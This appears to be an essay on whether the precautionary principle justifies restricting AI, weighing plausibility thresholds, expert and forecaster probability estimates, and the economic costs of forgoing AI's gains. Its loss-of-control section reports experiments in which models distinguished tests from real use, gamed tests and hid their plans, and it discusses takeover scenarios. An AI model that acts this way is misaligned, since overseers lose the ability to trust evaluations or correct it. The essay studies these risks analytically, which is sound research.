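Gardiner's requirement that outcomes be "realistic" excludes fantasies but gives little help with borderline cases. The philosopher David Resnik asks for scientific arguments that a threat is plausible, such as precedents or a good fit with what scientists already know. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks a threat can be plausible even if we believe it is almost impossible. That is a very low threshold, which a huge asteroid strike next year would meet.

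In a footnote to *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein points out a puzzle about Gardiner's condition. The principle is for people who cannot assign probabilities, but dismissing an outcome as unrealistic means judging its probability to be very low. He suggests Gardiner must mean that people sometimes know a likelihood is trivial.

That reading seems reasonable. A hiker bitten by a snake in an English wood can dismiss the idea that it was a cobra without knowing how likely an adder was.

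The puzzle also arises for the outcomes that people keep under consideration. Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, argues that any grounds for calling something a "real possibility" are some evidence for it, which we could express as a rough probability. He concludes that precaution is for cases where probabilities are unclear, not where there are none.

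This concession matters for maximin, which ignores probabilities. If the threshold is one in a million, any catastrophe that passes it has a probability between one in a million and one. Strictly speaking, that is bounded uncertainty, although the range is so wide that it is practically the same as having no probability estimate. As evidence narrows the range, the case for ignoring probabilities gets weaker.

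If the evidence supports a range of 0.001 to 10 percent, Hopster would plan for 10 percent. A regulator who put that figure into the earlier table would restrict the technology when the possible gain was 100 but allow it when the gain was 2,000. Under maximin, the regulator would restrict it in both cases.

### A mechanism instead of a number

Shue (2015), in *Uncertainty as the Reason for Action*, tries to set a threshold without numbers. His "anti-paranoia requirement" is that scientists understand the mechanism that would cause the losses and can see that the conditions for it are accumulating. Climate change meets the requirement because scientists know how greenhouse gases trap heat and can measure the gases building up. If the possible losses are also massive and preventing them would not cost too much, Shue thinks people must act. He stresses that an unknown probability is not necessarily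 small.

A mechanism alone would not be enough. In Manson's story of a crop ban that ends in war, each step has a familiar mechanism, since bans can reduce harvests and hungry people sometimes fight. But if the story had four steps, each with a 1 percent chance of following from the one before, the chance of the whole sequence would be one in 100 million. Shue's requirement excludes the story only because its conditions, such as food shortages, are not visibly accumulating.

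Shue still requires some judgment of probability, since he says the likelihood must be "significant". But scientists can support a claim about a mechanism with observations that others can check, which they could not do for an invented figure of 3 percent. This is a fairly good answer to Sunstein, because people still make a rough judgment of likelihood but have something better than a guess to base it on.

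A test that always required a known mechanism would miss some real dangers, as it would have missed chlorofluorocarbons in 1930. Shue's conditions are sufficient for action but not necessary, so he could still support precautions against a danger that does not meet them. For the same reason, his test cannot show which dangers people may ignore.

Besides a mechanism, Hopster looks for independent lines of evidence, agreement among experts and historical precedents, and asks whether the system is prone to surprises. He thinks the fear that 5G phone networks damage health fails this test because it has no credible scientific basis. However, people would still have to decide how much each kind of evidence should count.

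A precautionary principle can also require too much evidence, because the last chance to prevent a disaster may come long before the disaster, while the evidence is still weak. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change considered a collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet unlikely this century. By 2014, Shue reports, researchers had found that a collapse was already under way and could not be stopped, although most of it would probably take another 200 to 300 years.

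### Carter and Peterson's two dilemmas

Carter and Peterson (2014), in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, argue that the knowledge condition contains two separate questions, how likely the activity is to cause the damage and how well the evidence supports that estimate. If we are certain that one project has a 30 percent chance of wiping out a species of salmon, and have weak evidence that another has an 80 percent chance, it isn't obvious which we should restrict first.

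Their first dilemma is whether worse harms should require less evidence. If the standard of evidence is the same for every harm, the principle gives no reason to act sooner on a possible catastrophe. If the standard varies with severity, someone has to decide how severe the harm is, and a conservation agency and a construction company may disagree about the salmon. Letting the most worried person decide would make the standard far too low. Averaging everyone's views would not help much either, because the company would always play down the harm and the agency would always object, however bad the damage really was.

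This is a serious problem for a principle that covers every kind of environmental harm, but less so for one limited to catastrophes. Builders and conservationists may disagree about the value of a salmon species, but they would agree that a million deaths are severe. Hopster also sets a minimum threshold that doesn't depend on severity. A threat must first be a real possibility, and only then does a worse outcome reduce the further evidence needed. Otherwise, the principle could apply to a threat with no evidence behind it, as long as the imagined outcome was bad enough.

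The second dilemma concerns how to combine an estimate with people's confidence in it. The argument goes as follows:

1. A precautionary principle must ignore negligible risks, or it would restrict almost everything.
2. Suppose that a risk is negligible if it is no more than one in a billion. A scientist estimates that a chemical has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing cancer, but the estimate has only a 1 percent chance of being right. Nobody should call that risk negligible.
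3. Multiplying the two numbers gives one in 100 billion. The less we trust the estimate, the safer the chemical appears, which is the wrong result.
4. Multiplying our confidence by the chance that the chemical is safe gives a more sensible result, but Carter and Peterson see no principled reason to do the calculation that way round.
5. The alternative is to set separate thresholds for the risk and for confidence in the estimate. Small differences in confidence can then matter far too much.

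For example, suppose regulators ignore a risk only if the estimate is below one in a billion and they are at least 95 percent confident in it:

| Chemical | Estimated risk | Confidence | Negligible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Just under one in a billion | 95.1% | Yes |
| B | One in a trillion | 94.9% | No |

B's estimated risk is about a thousand times smaller than A's, but only A's counts as negligible. Carter and Peterson add that people could ask how confident they are in their confidence, and so on without end.

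Hopster replies that multiplication works if the outcome stays fixed at the realistic worst case. Suppose that, after allowing for doubts about the models, scientists think the North Sea could rise by at most two meters this century. Weaker evidence for a two-meter rise then makes that rise less credible. He argues that Carter and Peterson's puzzle arises because they let doubt about the evidence bring in even worse outcomes.

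His solution is incomplete. Suppose a climate model gives an 18 percent chance that an ice sheet will start to collapse by 2050, and scientists are 50 percent confident in the model. Multiplying the two gives 9 percent, but this assumes that the ice sheet cannot start to collapse by then if the model is wrong. If the chance in that case is 40 percent, the total probability of the same outcome is 29 percent.

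In general, if *c* is the chance that the estimate is right, *p* is the estimate and *q* is the chance of harm if the estimate is wrong, the overall probability is

*cp* + (1 − *c*)*q*.

Multiplying *c*, the confidence in an estimate, by *p*, the estimated risk, gives only the first term of the overall risk, so it sets a minimum. If that minimum is above the threshold, the threat is plausible enough for the principle to apply. If it is below, people still need to consider *q*, the chance of harm if the estimate is wrong, which may be the number they know least about. With 99 percent confidence in a one-in-a-billion estimate, and a one-in-1,000 chance of harm if it is wrong, the overall risk is about one in 100,000. People can therefore dismiss a catastrophe on the basis of a tiny estimate only if they are extremely sure of the reasoning behind it.

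Another objection is that any plausibility threshold makes decisions too sensitive to where it is set. Hopster answers that a threshold can be vague and still have clear cases on either side. That is true, but a threat that barely passes would still trigger maximin in full. Matching the precaution to the strength of the evidence helps, and Hopster suggests that preliminary findings may call mainly for more research.

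### Mad threats

Read argues in *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning* that it is a mistake to look for a criterion of plausibility. He helped write the paper that limits precaution to ruin, and he wants strong action against threats that nobody can quantify. Critics say this would oblige us to guard against every mad threat too, such as, in Read's example, a Giant Pumpkin that takes revenge on the Earth. He replies that no formula separates mad threats from credible ones, and that we don't need one because sane people can tell the difference.

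He bases this on *On Certainty*, the last writings of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who argued that a doubt needs grounds and that someone who tried to doubt everything could not begin. On this view, we don't have to disprove the Giant Pumpkin, because we have no reason to fear it.

This is convincing about pumpkins but less useful when sensible people disagree, as Read's own treatment of AI shows. He did not call the idea of AI eliminating humanity mad, but he was "less bothered" by it than some others were, because he expected people either to scale back their use of technology or to suffer a climate-driven collapse before AI became dangerous enough. That forecast looks weaker now that AI has advanced so far without either happening. To settle such a disagreement, people would have to examine the evidence for each step, much as Shue and Hopster recommend.

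### Which AI catastrophes are credible?

Mass-casualty misuse of AI, such as a terrorist using a model to make a biological weapon, has a fairly familiar mechanism. Epidemics have killed millions of people, and lack of expertise is one of the main obstacles to starting one deliberately. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* cites an international expert consensus that frontier models are already lowering the expertise needed, as they improve at tasks such as designing pathogens. OpenAI has warned that such abilities could help people with minimal expertise create biological threats, according to *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026).

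These warnings come from people who know the field or the models well, but they do not show that an amateur could carry out the whole attack. Better evidence would come from experiments in which novices try harmless laboratory tasks with and without a model's help. Meta claims that its Muse Spark model refuses 98 percent of requests about bioweapons, but a refusal rate does not measure how much help the model could give if it complied.

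Loss of control means that AI systems act against people's wishes and people can no longer stop them. Researchers have directly observed parts of a possible mechanism for how this could happen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experiments in which models could tell tests from real use. Some also found ways to score well on a test without doing the task properly, and learned to hide their plans to do so. A model that behaved well only during tests could pass the checks meant to catch it. Models have also become better at acting on their own and at automating AI research.

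Researchers have not shown that these parts would combine into a catastrophe. A model might cheat on a test without having a lasting aim that conflicts with its developer's, or it might have such an aim but be easy to shut down. The report finds too little evidence to tell reliably whether today's abilities and tendencies would lead to a loss of control.

Under Shue's test, there is stronger evidence of a mechanism for misuse, but stronger evidence of accumulating conditions for loss of control. Loss of control probably does not meet his requirement of a well-understood mechanism, but it seems to qualify as a real possibility in Hopster's sense, because several kinds of experiment point towards it. Misuse qualifies more easily because it does not require a model to have its own aims.

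Other material shows only that an AI catastrophe is conceivable. A scenario in which a superintelligent system kills everyone with a technology that nobody can describe offers no mechanism to examine. A story about conquering the world that a model writes at a user's request is no better evidence. Campaigns for "red lines" in AI list dangers such as unauthorized self-replication and power-seeking, but these lists do not show that any model has such abilities.

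A danger can be credible enough to investigate before anyone knows whether it justifies compulsory safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it is still hard to tell when the chance of models escaping control becomes high enough to warrant such safeguards. Even if governments agreed on a threshold, they might not notice a model crossing it, because its abilities could combine in ways that nobody yet understands well.

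## Can probabilities be assigned to an AI catastrophe?

Probabilities of an AI catastrophe are hard to justify, even though they are easy to produce. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment of humanity. The models put the risk at 10 percent, but that figure probably reflects their training data, which includes published polls of experts. Their answers give a government no reason to act on 10 percent rather than 1 or 30.

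A probability is well grounded if people can support it with a record of how often similar events have happened, a tested causal model, agreement among informed people who formed their views separately, or a forecaster's good record on similar questions. Without any of these, the number only measures how worried somebody is, which may be worth knowing but doesn't turn Knightian uncertainty into risk.

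### Past frequencies and causal models

People can sometimes estimate the chance of a catastrophe that nobody has seen. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and know how frequency falls as energy rises, so they can extrapolate to large ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them work out how big an impact would need to be to darken the sky and ruin farming worldwide.

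In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use this example to show what is missing for AI. Forecasters have compared an AI catastrophe to the Industrial Revolution, the extinction of animal species and accidents that killed many people. We can't infer from any of these how likely it is that someone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

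Counting the deaths AI has already caused would not help much either. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that there are too few for a reliable trend. The trend would also describe today's systems, not the future ones people fear.

For some of the dangers, there are historical data. Losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. Experts surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* expect $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. These forecasts start from real data, and within a few years they can be checked against actual losses. Nobody has comparable data for misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its developers did not intend.

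Causal models of an AI catastrophe exist only as outlines. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) traces six kinds of catastrophe from a hazard, such as a model's knowledge of biology, to the final harm. These pathways can help people find places to intervene, but Chin assigns no probabilities to the steps. Other researchers have estimated when AI might match human abilities by comparing its computing power with the brain's. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the assumptions behind such estimates are far shakier than those behind estimates of asteroid risk, and that even a correct date would not show whether people would lose control of AI.

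### What experts believe

In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers answered the question that Kauk later put to the language models. Their median answer was 5 percent and their mean was 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because some researchers gave very high probabilities.

The year before, the Forecasting Research Institute had run a tournament in which 169 people spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. Some were experts on particular dangers and others were "superforecasters", people who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent.

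For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The worried group gave a 20 percent chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the skeptical group gave 0.12 percent. An existential catastrophe here means one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's future.

The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters. Between May and June 2026, it asked them how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of the world's people die within five years. If AI progress is slow until 2030, the median expert gives this a 0.08 percent chance by 2030, 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100. If progress is rapid, so that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks, the figures are 1, 5 and 10 percent.

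Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), a group led by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, reported much more alarming numbers in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In late 2025, they surveyed 272 specialists from 37 countries in three rounds. Between rounds, the specialists saw one another's anonymous answers and reasons and could revise their own. Each rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. Their average estimates gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies took no new measures. With practical, cost-effective measures, five risks stayed above 10 percent and none fell below 5 percent.

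| Respondents | Outcome | By | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | No date | 5% (median) |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | Over 10% of people die | 2100 | 2% (median) |
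| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | Over 10% of people die | 2100 | 10% (median) |
| MIT and Queensland specialists, 2025 | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion lost or comparable harm, from dangerous AI capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |

Much of the difference between these figures arises because they refer to different outcomes. Ten percent of the world's population is about 800 million people. The specialists' threshold of a million deaths is 800 times lower, and a purely financial disaster could also count. With a lower threshold of 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, the institute's median expert gives a 62 percent chance by 2050, and the median superforecaster gives 70 percent.

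Differences in definition cannot explain why people answering the same question disagree so much. In the tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction at 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at close to zero. In the later project, the two groups' starting estimates differed by a factor of more than 160, and the 22 participants had every opportunity to clear up misunderstandings. If there were an accepted way to derive a probability from the evidence, informed people who had spent months on the question should have ended up closer together.

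Individual experts are also unsure of their own answers. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty, neither of which a median shows.

### Who answers, and how the question is worded

Estimates can differ tenfold depending on who is asked and how. At a public event at Harvard, the audience's median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was about 50 percent, compared with 5 percent among the AI researchers. People who attend a talk about AI risk are likely to be worried already. The organizers had also changed the question to ask about "unimpeded" AI development, and had people choose from ranges instead of filling in a blank.

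Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their specialists may have been unusually concerned, particularly since each rated only the risks in their own field. Critics of the 2023 survey of researchers have similarly complained that unworried people gave up partway through. AI Impacts' *FAQ* states that 95 percent of those who started the survey finished it, and that the median would still be 5 percent if all the dropouts had been among the least worried. This answers the complaint about dropouts well, but it doesn't show what the researchers who never replied would have said.

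The wording of a question can affect estimates even more than the choice of respondents. The tournament's organizers asked 912 college graduates for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2 percent. When they gave people from the same sample examples of very unlikely events and asked for odds instead of percentages, the estimates fell by a factor of about a million. Most people rarely think about the difference between one in a hundred and one in a million, and in percentages they tend to express "very unlikely" as 1 or 2.

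This may have affected the specialists too. Saeri and colleagues asked them to divide 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Someone who thought a catastrophe had a one-in-10,000 chance would have had to write 0.01, and many people would probably write 1 or 5 instead to show that they had not ruled it out. That could partly explain why none of 24 very different risks came out below 5 percent.

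Organizers of forecasting panels can also misread their own questions. The Forecasting Research Institute revised *Introducing LEAP* after a critic noticed that it had treated predictions about how the panel would later judge AI progress as probabilities of the progress itself.

Neil Thompson, who worked on the MIT study, said in MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) that the nuclear power and aviation industries would consider a 10 percent risk intolerable. The comparison is fair if the specialists' estimates are right. But those industries have decades of data on how often parts and procedures fail, while Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". The study is better evidence of which dangers specialists consider worst than of how likely any of them is.

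### Forecasting records

The tournament's results so far give governments little reason to trust one group of forecasters over the other. By September 2025, the outcomes of 38 of its 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate, and that neither group's members had individually beaten the simple assumption that nothing would change.

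Both groups had underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent.

The experts were less wrong about AI's progress, but that does not show they are more likely to be right about its dangers. Predicting how capable AI will become is a different task from predicting whether it will kill people. When the institute compared participants' accuracy across all 38 questions with their views on long-term risks, it found almost no correlation.

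Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a longer track record would not settle the matter. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1 percent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their forecasts differ on only one event in a hundred. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the better forecaster would score better.

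That number depends on testing people with ordinary questions. Suppose instead that the cautious forecaster gave a 1 percent chance to each of 300 independent disasters and none of them happened. If the forecasts were accurate, the chance of that result would be only about 5 percent, so it would be some evidence that the forecaster had exaggerated the risks. The main obstacle is that nobody has 300 independent questions that resemble the loss of control over a superintelligent system.

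### Building an estimate from parts

Forecasters often do better when they divide a difficult question into easier ones. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, do this by asking how humanity could survive AI. They describe four ways:

- Scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful AI has goals that do not lead it to destroy humanity.
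- People can reliably detect and disable any system that does have such goals.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each has a 50 percent chance of working, given that the ones before it have failed, the chance of destruction is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25 percent.

The chance that all four fail is one in 10,000 for someone who gives each a 90 percent chance of working, and about 66 percent for someone who gives each 10 percent. Even small differences matter, since raising each estimate from 50 percent to 60 lowers the chance that all four fail to about 2.6 percent, and reducing each to 40 raises it to about 13 percent.

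The philosophers do not claim to have measured any of these chances. They mainly argue that confidence about survival requires strong opinions. Someone who sees an 80 percent chance that science or a ban will stop AI from becoming extremely powerful must also be at least 75 percent confident that humanity would survive if it did, to keep the total chance of destruction below 5 percent. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), a reply to the article, welcomes this change of starting point.

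The calculation is a useful check on anyone who dismisses the danger without saying why. But the total depends on how people divide up the question. Adding a fifth way to survive, also with a 50 percent chance, would lower the total from 6.25 percent to about 3.1 percent. Each chance also assumes that the earlier protections have failed. The same competition between countries that prevents a ban could also lead companies to neglect safety. In the extreme case where the four protections always succeed or fail together, the chance of destruction would be 50 percent.

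The figures are also hard to compare with the surveys, because the article covers a few thousand years and counts a permanent loss of human autonomy as destruction.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) starts with detailed stories instead of broad categories. Its approach is modeled on an exercise under a US terrorism insurance law, in which insurers had to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb in Atlanta. The instructions specified the street corner, the time of day, the amount of explosive, the quantity of radioactive cesium and the direction of the wind.

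One of their own stories concerns a terrorist who uses an AI model to find a nerve agent that is cheap to make, gets into a laboratory to produce it, and leaves traces in 20 New York subway cars on a winter morning. The procedure would work like this:

1. An agency writes the story.
2. Insurance underwriters, working separately, estimate how likely the event is over some period and how much damage it would do.
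3. The underwriters also follow real events and adjust their estimates.
4. The agency combines the estimates, publishes them with the story, and writes another.

Suppose underwriters estimated that the subway attack would happen once in 200 years and cost $10 billion, and that a separate attack on the power grid would happen once in 1,000 years and cost $1 trillion. The expected losses are $50 million and $1 billion a year, for a total of $1.05 billion. If the estimates are right, this total is a minimum, because it leaves out every disaster nobody has imagined yet. Each new scenario should bring the total closer to the true expected loss, as long as it doesn't repeat a disaster already counted.

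Separating the writers from the underwriters is sensible, because people who have just invented a vivid disaster may overestimate its likelihood. But the Atlanta exercise asked insurers mainly about losses. Insurers know what buildings and hospital treatment cost, but not how often a terrorist with an AI model would succeed. The method will therefore probably estimate damage well and probability much less reliably. Its detailed stories could still lead to better evidence, because someone can test whether a model would give the terrorist the instructions and whether an amateur could follow them.

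Carpenter and colleagues think AI goes beyond Knightian uncertainty, because people cannot list the disasters it might cause. This is true of the ways a catastrophe could happen, but less true of the catastrophe itself, which can be described clearly as, for example, "more than 10 percent of people die." Not knowing every route to that outcome makes it hard to put an upper limit on its probability, but people can still name it as an outcome that a precautionary principle should cover.

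### Are the numbers good enough for policy?

In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein asks whether the probability that AI will cause horrific harm in the next 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 percent. People who define probability by past frequencies can't answer. He doubts that Bayesians, who treat probability as a degree of belief and revise it as evidence comes in, have any basis for choosing one of these figures.

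Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a legitimate government owes people a reason they could be expected to accept when it limits their freedom, especially when the burden falls much more heavily on some than on others. A ban on openly released models, for example, would hurt companies and researchers who rely on them. If the only reason for the ban is a forecaster's guess, those people can reasonably reject it. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict AI development based on such estimates, and should choose policies that help across a range of risk estimates, including a negligible one.

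Bayesians reply that everyone who makes a decision relies on some judgment of likelihood, so it is better to state that judgment. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, written by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, points out that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on such a judgment themselves. They think restrictions on AI development would probably increase the danger, and they have no more past cases to support that belief than the people they criticize have for theirs.

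Stating numbers also allows others to check them, as an example in the reply unintentionally shows. It describes someone who puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million and the chance of a major cyberattack by AI at 1 percent. If the attack happens, this person raises the risk estimate to one in 1,000. But that breaks the rules of probability. Even if an existential catastrophe could happen only after such an attack, the estimate could rise at most a hundredfold, to one in 10,000. Nobody could have found this mistake if the person had only gone from "very unlikely" to "a bit more worrying".

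Forecasts can also follow events better than commentators do. On Metaculus, the estimated chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine rose from 34 percent in mid-December 2021 to 70 percent on February 11, 2022, 13 days before the invasion began. Newspapers were still publishing confident articles on both sides. But wars are common, and the forecasters could follow news of the crisis and learned the outcome within weeks. Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* (2026) recommends assigning and updating likelihoods whenever decision makers must act under uncertainty. For AI, updating the estimate may be more valuable than the initial estimate itself.

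The Bayesians are right that refusing to give a number doesn't avoid judging how likely a catastrophe is, but Narayanan and Kapoor are also right that no single number is solid enough to justify a costly policy by itself. However, their own rule, that governments should adopt only policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, is biased towards inaction. If the grounds for 10 percent are poor, so are the grounds for treating the risk as negligible, and a government that follows the rule has in effect chosen the lowest estimate. It would be fairer to ask whether a policy makes sense across the whole range of estimates that people can defend, including the highest.

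### Misuse and loss of control

That range depends on the type of catastrophe. It is narrowest for misuse, because there are records of past cybercrime, epidemics and attempted terrorism. Researchers can also measure some of the steps involved, such as how often amateurs succeed at laboratory work with a model's help.

The specialists in the MIT study put the chance of a catastrophe from AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks at 21 percent by 2030, or 12 percent with practical safeguards. The 95 percent confidence interval for the first figure, 15.1 to 27.5 percent, shows only how much the average might change with a different sample of specialists, not where the true risk probably lies. The figure also combines expensive cyberattacks with engineered pandemics, which are much rarer and much worse. Misuse is therefore a case of bounded uncertainty. The bounds for biological attacks are fairly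 wide, but experiments could narrow them.

Loss of control could be sudden or gradual. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a takeover by an uncontrollable superintelligence, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller harms weaken political and economic systems until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

A sudden takeover fails all four tests. It has never happened, nobody has tested a model of the whole process, informed people's estimates differ by a factor of more than 100, and good forecasters share no particular view. One can still argue for a lower bound on its probability. Suppose a skeptic is 95 percent sure of an argument that a takeover is impossible, and thinks the chance would be 2 percent if the argument were wrong. The overall chance is then 0.1 percent, close to the skeptical group's 0.12 percent. To reach one in a million,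 the skeptic would have to be 99.995 percent sure of the argument, which is hard to justify for a technology that has surprised most forecasters.

The 2 percent is a guess, so this lower bound is a reasoned judgment. No similar argument supports an upper bound. The worried group's 20 percent is the opinion of a few people, and the evidence does not rule out a higher figure. A sudden takeover is the closest of the three dangers to Knightian uncertainty.

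Gradual loss of control is harder to define but easier to observe. For example, the Economist Intelligence Unit classifies countries as democratic or authoritarian, so forecasters can predict changes and check whether they were right. The institute's median expert gives a roughly 25 percent chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of the eight largest economies that are now democracies will become authoritarian by 2040. The MIT specialists gave an 18 percent chance of a catastrophe by 2030 from AI concentrating power and wealth in a few hands.

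Countries have recovered from dictatorship before, and nobody knows at what point AI would make recovery impossible. People can estimate a probability range for many of the steps towards a gradual loss of control, but they have almost no basis for estimating the probability that those steps will make the loss permanent.

### Deciding with a range

If the estimated probability range for misuse is narrow enough, regulators can use break-even analysis. Suppose safeguards costing $1 billion a year would halve the chance of a biological attack that would do $1 trillion in damage. The safeguards are worth the money if the annual chance of an attack without them is above 0.2 percent. If experiments and past cases support a range of 0.5 to 2 percent, regulators should adopt the safeguards, even without applying maximin or adding a premium for catastrophes.

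It is harder to assign a probability to a sudden takeover. Suppose people accept 0.1 percent as the lower bound and 20 percent as a rough upper bound. This is close to the range of 1 to 20 percent in the earlier illustration of Stewart's rule, and the rule again favors restricting the technology if the possible gain is 100 but allowing it if the gain is 2,000. Maximin favors restriction in both cases and doesn't use the little that people do know about the probability.

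A weak lower bound is more useful under the irreversible-harm principle. In the earlier example of a project that could lose 30,000, a year's study was worthwhile if the probability of harm was above about 0.03 percent, so a lower bound of 0.1 percent is enough to justify it. But if a year's delay cost 100 instead of 10, the threshold would rise to about 0.33 percent, which falls inside the range, and the answer would no longer be clear. The study would also have to reveal whether the project was dangerous, and a year of research on AI might not.

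Even the weakest version of Sunstein's catastrophic-harm principle can justify heavy spending at the lower bound. A 0.1 percent chance of losing 800 million people is an expected loss of 800,000 lives. At $6 million per life, removing that risk completely would be worth up to $4.8 trillion. But a precaution that removed only a hundredth of the risk would be worth up to $48 billion. Forecasters know even less about how well a precaution would work than about how likely the catastrophe is.

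If control is lost gradually, regulators can use a range of probabilities for each step to tell when a country is in more danger than before. To apply the irreversible-harm principle, they would also need some idea of how much harder each step makes it to turn back, which the surveys did not cover.

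## Do AI's benefits, and the dangers of stopping it, defeat the case for precaution?

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by the legal scholars Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, argues that international law already requires states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction. Its reasons are that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, so a lack of scientific certainty cannot excuse inaction against an irreversible threat, and that human rights law requires states to protect life.

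They acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the principle's exact content. They also say it is generally agreed that the risk is "non-zero", but that establishes only the bare possibility in Manson's catastrophe principle. The experiments in which models recognized tests and hid their plans would be a firmer basis for the duty.

Even if this duty exists, it is much weaker than a duty to stop. A government could comply by making developers test their models, report accidents and keep a way to shut systems down, while letting them continue building AI. Governments protect life on the roads with speed limits and driving tests, and are not expected to ban cars. To justify a ban on AI development, someone would also have to show that no lesser measure reduces the risk enough, and that the ban's downsides would not be too great.

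### How much would people mind losing the gains?

Sunstein's main objection to eliminating AI's worst-case scenarios is that people would lose extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, he adds that regulators should also consider the best cases, which may include "miracles". But he ends the article by calling strong protective measures reasonable, even at the risk of taking too many precautions, when the odds of a catastrophe are unknown and it would be imprudent to wait and learn. He gives AI as an example.

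These views are compatible, because a strong measure can reduce a danger without removing the worst case. But Sunstein doesn't say which measures he would accept for AI, or how much of the gain he would give up.

AI seems to fail Rawls's condition that people care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum. But people who are already comfortable may not mind going without even an enormous amount of extra money, and economists have tried to measure how much they would mind.

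Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10 percent a year, compared with about 2 percent in the United States over the past 150 years. Each year of using it carries a fixed chance of ending humanity. To keep the model simple, he assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once, and that the survivors' consumption then stays constant forever. It is worth using the AI for longer as long as

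*v* < *g* / *δ*,

where *g* is the growth rate, *δ* is the yearly risk of extinction and *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so *v* is about 6.

If the yearly risk is 1 percent, *g*/*δ* is 10 and the AI is worth using. If the risk is 2 percent, *g*/*δ* is 5 and society should stop immediately. The highest acceptable risk is about 1.7 percent a year, but it would be 0.5 percent if AI produced growth of only 3 percent.

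As people get richer, *v* rises, because they have more to lose and extra consumption matters less to them. How fast it rises depends on a number that economists call γ. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When it is 2 or more, well-being approaches a ceiling. With a yearly risk of 1 percent, Jones gets very different results:

| γ | Years of using the AI | Final consumption | Total risk of extinction accepted |
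|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

The difference arises because well-being has a ceiling. When γ is 2, well-being is 6 today on Jones's scale and can never exceed 7. Even infinite wealth would therefore justify at most a one-in-seven risk of extinction, and that assumes living standards would otherwise never improve. After a century of 2 percent growth, well-being would be about 6.86, and infinite wealth would justify a risk of only about 2 percent.

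For wealth, then, Rawls's condition may come close to holding in rich countries but is less likely to hold in poor ones. Jones points out that people who consume little would be more willing to gamble, because extra consumption would change their lives more.

Jones acknowledges that he made up the yearly risks of 1 and 2 percent. A government could use his model to judge whether a given risk is worth taking, but would have to estimate the actual risk some other way.

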